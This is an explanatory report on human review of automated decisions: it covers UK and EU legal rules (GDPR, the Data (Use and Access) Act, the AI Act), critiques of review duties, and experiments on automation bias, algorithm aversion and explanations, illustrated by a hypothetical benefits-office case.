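Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Tight restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

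Under the new text, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a point the old text left vague. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. A minister can declare by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful. The test is easier for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the equivalent rules if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the result. The Act does not require anyone to use that opportunity well.

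*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expands on the definition. A reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision and the training to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the output before the decision reaches the person it affects. This applies to every case, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

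In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a personnel manager is meaningfully involved because they review the records before issuing a warning. In another, a shop decides which payment cards it takes, and a machine accepts or refuses cards accordingly. The machine makes no decision because it only applies a rule that a human has set. That reasoning doesn't extend to the benefits office's cut-off of 40. A human set the cut-off too, but the score comes from an evaluation of Dana's details.

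The office sends Tomas only the 500 claims that the system recommends holding and pays the other 1,500 automatically. Under the test, those 1,500 decisions are solely automated, however carefully Tomas reviews the 500. They need the legal safeguards because the ICO counts approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with legal effect.

Practice seems to lag behind the definition. The regulator's draft assessment of the guidance, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

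### Discretion in Wisconsin and Canada

American courts have relied on the judge's discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing. It required the scores to come with a list of known concerns about the tool, and held that a score could inform parts of a sentence but not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the scores.

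Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in showing a judge a score that is not allowed to change any. Even if the score only prompts the judge to think again, that helps only if the judge sometimes reaches a different answer.

In the European ruling, OQ's score fell under Article 22 because it strongly influenced the bank, while in the Wisconsin ruling, Loomis's scores were acceptable because they supposedly had no influence. Applying either ruling requires knowing how much the score mattered. Judges may not be able to tell, since Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people to give risk more weight than other considerations without realising it.

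Canada's directive on automated decisions, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, requires a human to make a federal agency's final decision when its impact is likely to be "high" or "very high". The process must also include specific points for human intervention.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on whether a machine decided alone. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems even when a human makes the final decision. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, asylum, criminal justice, credit scoring and public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

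The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively". Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

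The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, which in the example is the benefits office. The office must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses the system on them.

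Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, to make reviewers aware of automation bias. But tiredness, workload and time pressure also contribute to the bias, and those depend on the deployer. Article 26, which covers deployers, never mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its requirements on competence and support should still cover it, because Parliament and Council were unlikely to name this one psychological bias and yet intend to leave out half of its causes. Their interpretation is plausible but not yet established.

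Being aware of automation bias would not help Tomas see a difference between groups. To look for one, the office may need data on claimants' ethnic origin or health, which data protection law restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The regulation states that this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

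### Which duties apply in December 2026

The same amendment postponed the rules on human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both behind schedule.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies, since May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Apply, since 5 February 2026 |
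| AI Act, Article 4 (staff knowledge of AI) | Applies, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Not postponed, but its reach is uncertain |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for uses in Annex III | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for products in Annex I | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

For now, the AI Act does not require the office to give Tomas authority, or the provider to warn him about automation bias. Article 4 does apply to his training. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since July they have only had to "take measures to support" that knowledge, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

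A transitional rule exempts some systems for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system into service before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A lender that buys an older credit-scoring model in 2028 might therefore get one that was not designed to meet Article 14.

### The explanation that Dana can demand

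The GDPR spreads the right to an explanation over several provisions. Article 22 does not mention it. A recital in the preamble, which explains the law without creating duties, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where the decision is solely automated. OQ would have lost this Article 15 right if SCHUFA had won.

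The court explained what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated the customer's credit too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling partly addresses secrecy and the reader's lack of training, but a model so complex that its own developers can't explain a score remains a problem.

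All this applies only if the machine made the decision. If Tomas is meaningfully involved, Dana loses, or at least can no longer count on, the special right to learn the logic behind her score. In Britain, a person can likewise demand information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but the Act guarantees this only for solely automated decisions. That may be a fair exchange if Tomas really considers the claim. If he only appears to, Dana gets neither his judgement nor the safeguards, and she would have to show from outside the office that he did not really consider it.

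Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it still applies when a human reviews that output. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". On that wording, Dana could learn that a score of 60 led the office to look at her claim and that Tomas then held the payment because of her bank statements, but probably not why she scored 60. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation.

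Dana may not be able to use Article 86 yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, had given 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the amendment did not postpone it. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The office could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Dana could answer that Annex III already lists systems like this one, and that lawmakers would have delayed her right explicitly if they had wanted to.

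### Green's case against review duties

Green starts from experiments in which people were bad at telling when an algorithm was wrong. If reviewers in public offices are no better, requiring human review removes few errors but makes a doubtful system easier to defend. Austria's employment service, for instance, used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public objected, described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Allegheny County's human services department argued that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion.

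Green argues that an agency should repair an algorithm that needs many overrides or leaves out something essential to the decision, and stop using it if it can't be repaired. This is too strict when the missing fact is rare, such as Dana's letter from the accountant, because the model may still be useful for most claims. Green's own scheme leaves some room for this, since it allows a trustworthy algorithm to inform decisions that need a lot of discretion if rigorous research shows a benefit.

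The other half of the objection is that a rule that makes the reviewer the safeguard also makes the reviewer the obvious person to punish. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

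Green proposes that agencies be required to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show in a written report that the use crosses no "red line", that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If a human is to review the output, the agency would also need evidence that people can do this. Green suggests low-cost experiments with members of the public to find obvious failures, then experiments with the staff who will use the tool, and monitoring once it is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the council has discussed a published report and given its approval.

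Under this scheme, somebody would have had to test Tomas's review before the office relied on it. The public vote is the weaker part. A council can approve a bad algorithm or reject a good one, and Green concedes that properly involving the public is still an open challenge. He wants a vote because some objections have nothing to do with errors. A flawless reviewer would not satisfy somebody who thinks the police should not scan faces at all, and might even make that person's case harder to argue.

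### Could a regulator enforce effective review?

Laux and Ruschemeier offer a partial answer to Green. Because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", they argue, a provider cannot comply just by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. It must check whether its measures work or risk a substantial fine. The AI Act's duties bind the provider and the deployer, so a fine would fall on them rather than on the official at the screen, the target Green fears. If Tomas has forty seconds to review each claim, for example, the regulator would act against his office.

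Proving that case would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, since Tomas might have made the same mistake unaided. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the realistic route for now. An expert could examine what the office told its reviewers and check the time stamps for signs that nobody was paying attention. The logging duties would therefore matter as much as the oversight duty.

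Even good logs will not help where people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a recruitment tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool misses the threshold by one candidate. A reviewer who approves the list may have deferred to the tool, or may have looked at the candidates and found the choice fair. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such ratios, so it would not settle which happened.

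Enforcement could also lead reviewers to override the model too often. The AI Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a cautious provider has a reason to design screens that encourage overrides. If the model is accurate, these overrides could easily add more errors than they remove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one could read the Act as accepting such errors to keep humans in charge of decisions, although the errors would harm deployers and the people whose correct results a reviewer overturns.

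They propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, so that the meaning of "effective" changes with the evidence. Delays to these standards led the EU to postpone Articles 14 and 26.

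## Experiments with biased or wrong recommendations

To show that Tomas defers to the recommendations on his screen, an expert witness would need to know which ones were wrong, and the office's files seldom contain that information. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing which recommendations will be wrong or biased, showing them to reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers correct. Many also have a second group decide without recommendations, which provides the "human alone" baseline that agencies usually lack.

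### Early experiments

Green and Chen, in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), paid members of the public to predict what defendants would do if a court released them before trial. Some participants also saw the prediction of a model fitted to US Justice Department data, which led them to rate black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on this work and a similar experiment with loans, adds that people who saw the scores became more averse to risk. The participants were not judges, but the result raised the possibility that reviewers who see a score might add bias as well as fail to remove it.

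In the best-known medical example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), published four years later, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is a rough calculation for those 40 images.

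| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70 per cent of the time. On these figures, the two less experienced groups would have been right more often if they had copied every suggestion, while the very experienced readers were about one percentage point more accurate than the suggestions alone. Inexperienced readers corrected 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions but also departed from 20 per cent of the correct ones, which were more than twice as common.

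These percentages compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the same people would have read the images unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides that baseline for brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The difference between the groups is large, but with so few readers, one unusually careful person could account for a good part of it.

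Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks.

Excessive trust is only part of the explanation for these losses. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow and the AI responds to the same shadow, their agreement adds little evidence, but the radiologist takes it as a second opinion.

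Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, report that people doing an online fact-checking task gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident, so reviewers can distrust an AI and still check its work carelessly.

### When reviewers know that a system discriminates

Reviewers might resist a biased system if someone told them how it was biased. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested something close to this in a three-stage experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

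First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. To simulate a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much of it to return to the lender.

The researchers then fitted models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

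Finally, each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had counted towards an applicant's grade, so these professionals knew more about the system than most real reviewers do.

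The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory systems equally often, but they followed neither much. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation from either system. Because they so often rejected the recommendations, they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

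This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Reviewers can evidently reject many recommendations without offsetting the bias in the rest, so a high override rate does not show that they are removing bias.

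Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. Their regressions support a slightly weaker claim, that the fair system did not reduce the influence of those preferences. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, and this tendency was equally strong with the fair system, the generic system and no system.

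The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret, because a participant might reasonably have followed the discriminatory system to earn more. It rewarded professionals for picking applicants who did many sums or returned a lot of money, not for fairness. The generic models also seemed to predict better, with an accuracy of about 92 per cent against 85 for the fair ones. All these figures are probably too high, though, because the researchers did not set aside separate data for testing.

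However, real employers also reward performance. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) argues that agencies should stop relying on individual reviewers and oversee the whole process, with continuous monitoring of outcomes. Its experiment showed that reviewers failed to remove the bias, which supports the first part of this advice, but it did not test monitoring.

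### A biased tool and equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of Washington, analysed the choices of 528 people they had recruited in the United States through an online platform. They did not warn participants about bias, telling them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

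In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for the next stage. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men, and their names and student societies signalled their race. An attentive participant had to choose two candidates from one qualified pair and one from the other.

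Participants completed the first scenario without AI. They then received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the average preferences of three real language models or reversed them. The severely biased recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other. The researchers removed inattentive answers and some trials with faulty recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios to analyse. The table shows how often the tool and the participants favoured the white candidates.

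| Recommendations | High-status jobs: tool | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: tool | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
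| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants chose the two groups about equally often when they had no tool or a neutral one. When the tool was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias to within about six points. When the bias was severe, they mostly followed it but departed from the tool in 9 to 15 per cent of scenarios.

The 90 per cent in the table is how often participants favoured white candidates, not the share of places those candidates got. A participant who favoured white candidates gave them two places out of three, so the most they could have got was 67 per cent. With the severely pro-white tool, white candidates for high-status jobs got about 63 per cent of the places, compared with 50 per cent when there was no tool. That is still a serious disadvantage for everybody else, but a smaller one than the 90 per cent suggests.

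None of these choices was a mistake on its own, either. An earlier group of participants had rated the four qualified work histories as about equally good, so somebody with four minutes to decide could let the recommendation break the tie without seeming to choose a weaker candidate. This made the task a hard test of human review. It was also realistic in one respect, because Tomas cannot see a gap between groups in a single file either.

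The tool influenced even people who had a low opinion of it. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool was severely biased against those candidates. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 per cent on average when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones. When the bias ran the other way, they changed their choices by 49 per cent. This exploratory part of the analysis suggests that people mainly resist the kind of bias they expect. According to Wilson and colleagues, the earlier hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet* also found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

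The researchers also tried an implicit-association test as a possible remedy. In such a test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in their speed indicate which ideas they associate with each other. Employers sometimes use these tests in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took a test on race and social status before choosing candidates, and others afterwards. The preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13 per cent higher among those who took the test first.

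That 13 per cent is a trend, not an established effect. The order of the tasks significantly changed how participants treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones, but no comparison between individual pairs of conditions was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. The significant result also concerned which candidates participants preferred, and the analysis gave no clear sign that the test made them less inclined to follow the tool. An employer could not rely on the test to protect applicants from a biased model.

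It is hard to say why American participants copied the tool so closely when European professionals largely ignored theirs. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals had other grounds for choosing. The professionals had also written down their own preferences first and had heard what each system took into account. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time. Laboratory results alone cannot show which pattern is more common in real hiring, and field data on recruiters' decisions are better suited to that.

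### Changing only the label

A person who leaves a wrong recommendation unchanged may be deferring to a machine or just reluctant to change an existing answer. To separate these explanations, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, kept the wrong answer the same and changed only its supposed author.

In one experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10 on a piece of student work. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an algorithm had. A list next to the work showed which of the five answers were correct. In one version, four were correct, so the mark should have been 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the mark should have been 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher saw only one version and then entered their own mark.

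| Mark under review | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 where 8 was fair) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 where 2 was fair) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up further from the fair mark. The estimated effect was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differed by 0.2 points, or about 14 per cent.

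The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. On its own, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two cases.

Most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with AI. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given a harsh mark, they left it 1.4 points away from the fair one, and the algorithm label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to that. If an agency replaced its model with a junior official, reviewers would probably still fail to correct many mistakes. The extra deference to the algorithm could still hurt the person affected, though. If benefits officials behave as these teachers did, Tomas would be less willing to correct a wrongful hold on Dana's payment if a machine had placed it than if a colleague had.

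Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that a harsh algorithm is competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after entering their own marks, so they may have chosen ratings that justified those marks. The researchers also report that teachers considered the human grader more competent than the algorithm in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The effect seemed stronger among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain.

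### Errors that reviewers catch

Reviewers handle some errors better than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted four kinds of error.

The workers caught 82 per cent of the garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31 per cent of those that broke a rule about which figures count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Another figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the reporting standard well, and only 21 per cent of the workers judged it correctly. If Tomas followed this pattern, he would probably notice a transposed digit in Dana's postcode but could easily miss a misapplied rule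 on childcare income.

About 44 per cent of the workers had filled in a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among them, those with a more negative view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so an office that recruited sceptics might not get the same benefit.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right number after each rejection. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference to how people handled the rest. This weakens one possible explanation of the mammography result, that ten correct suggestions at the start lulled the readers, although ten is more than three and reading a mammogram is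 a very different task.

People can notice that an AI makes mistakes and still follow its wrong advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted images by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. The task was easy, and they made almost no errors on most images. On the one type of image where the AI's advice was wrong, people with the AI made more errors than people without it. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning would help. Afterwards, 93 per cent of those who had been warned and 82 per cent of those who had not said they had noticed errors in the AI's results. People who had accepted the biased advice most often tended to find it more helpful.

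The most encouraging result comes from court work. When someone sued in an American court never responds, the court can issue a default judgment for the other side, and nobody is there to point out defects in the claim. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks debt cases in Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. The assistant cites the passages behind each answer, and these citations are related to the explanations that other experiments vary.

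The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They chose at random who could use the assistant. They planted no errors, so the students faced only the assistant's own mistakes.

Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88 per cent of the time, the assistant alone 93 per cent, and students with the assistant 94 per cent. Students with the assistant were also about 26 per cent faster than students alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right. Their improvement over unaided students is statistically significant, but their one-point improvement over the assistant alone could be due to chance.

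The cases contained few real defects, so results for single requirements are uncertain. Students with the assistant spotted 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, while students without it spotted 11. For defects concerning the debtor's address, students spotted 12 of 19 with the assistant and 13 of 19 without it.

These students probably did better than the less experienced mammography readers because the legal requirements had fairly clear answers, a student could check a cited date in seconds, and the assistant was right far more often than the mammography suggestions. The experiment provides little evidence about bias, however. Worledge and colleagues changed the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender and found that the assistant was about equally accurate for all of them, so the students had no known gap between groups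 to close.

### From the laboratory to the office

Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to analyze. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and more than half of the emissions figures that Beck and colleagues scored contained an error. A benefits model might be wrong far less often. Tomas would then have less practice in finding errors and less reason to expect one, so he might miss a larger share of them. He would also see many more correct recommendations, and overturning even a small fraction of those could outweigh the errors he fixed. Simulated mistakes may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the same confusing form can lead both a real model and its reviewer to the wrong answer.

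The stakes in these experiments were low. The European professionals earned around five euros on average, and the Greek teachers earned a 50-cent donation to charity. People might concentrate harder when someone's rent depends on the answer. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for accuracy and saw no improvement, but the bonus was only 75 pence and went only to the best tenth, so the result is weak evidence of how people perform when the consequences are serious.

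Higher stakes don't guarantee careful review. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes for each default judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The law students were stricter, though they had nothing at stake and more than twice as much time.

Using lay participants seems to weaken these experiments less than one might expect. The teachers, radiologists and HR staff all left many errors uncorrected in tasks related to their own work. DHInsights, a health technology news site, reports an experiment in which doctors were no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay people had been in an earlier study by the same team. Extensive experience did help radiologists, so an agency should not assume that its newest staff will review as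 well as its most experienced.

Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether people grow careless or learn a tool's weak points over months. Participants could not ask a colleague about a doubtful case, and they received no complaints from applicants. In a benefits office, Dana would notice that her rent money had not arrived, and an appeal might correct an error that Tomas had missed. The interviews with the European professionals suggest that colleagues and managers can also make matters worse. An experiment that leaves out the organisation could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well human review works.

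The most important omission is private information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only facts the professionals could also see, and the teachers had a complete list of right and wrong answers. These designs make it easy to tell whether a reviewer corrected an error, but they remove the best reason for having a reviewer. Some of the Greek teachers, commenting on AI grading in general, stressed that a fair mark can depend on circumstances an AI may not take into account, such as a student's illness or learning difficulties. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did vary private information, and radiologists improved when they received facts about the patient that the AI lacked.

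## Experiments with explanations and changes to the review procedure

An office whose reviewers miss too many errors can give them more information about each prediction or change the review procedure, for example by requiring reviewers to make their own decision before they see the prediction. Most experiments on these remedies measure whether reviewers become more accurate, and fewer measure whether the gap between groups narrows.

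### What a screen can show

| Type of explanation | What the reviewer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Influential inputs | "Irregular earnings" and "missing payslip" raised Dana's score most | Whether those details should count, and what they stand in for |
| Highlighted image region | A coloured patch on the part of an X-ray that affected the result most | What the model detected there |
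| Readable model | The whole formula, with the points for each detail | Facts that the formula has no field for |
| Confidence figure | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right | The reason for the answer, and whether the estimate holds for childminders |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph of reasons for the answer | Whether the model reached its answer that way |

With a readable model, the screen shows the actual formula that produces the score. With a complex model, the contractor has to show an approximation. One method is to change the details of Dana's claim slightly many times, record how the score changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. This formula approximates the model only for claims very similar to Dana's, and the approximation may be poor.

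In *Explaining Models*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed more than 160 online workers four styles of explanation. Some styles were better at exposing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others at exposing inconsistent treatment of a particular person. The workers' existing views on algorithmic fairness also affected how they reacted to the explanations.

Confidence figures are easy to add and may help a little. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several forms of support across tasks. On visual reasoning, most of the gain came from the AI's answer itself. People who also saw the predicted probabilities were the most accurate and recovered from the most AI errors, but the differences between the formats were not significant.

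### Readable models

If opacity were the main obstacle, reviewers should catch more of a model's mistakes when they can read its whole formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments at Microsoft Research, in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

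All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either two of the facts or all eight. Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for.

People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict than people who didn't see it, so they had understood it. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

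The last two of the 12 test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected these mistakes less than those who couldn't. The result held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

The likely reason is that the formula gave people too much to read. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. If this carries over to benefits, a note that the model was trained on few childminders might help Tomas more than the complete formula. That is a guess, since the participants were lay people pricing apartments.

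### A biased model that highlights the wrong thing

In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice bias if an explanation pointed to it. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was present.

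Participants assessed the first two patients without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73 per cent. They saw a model's predictions for the next six patients and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. The researchers assigned 226 participants to see the predictions with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

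Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, but not the lungs.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
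|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

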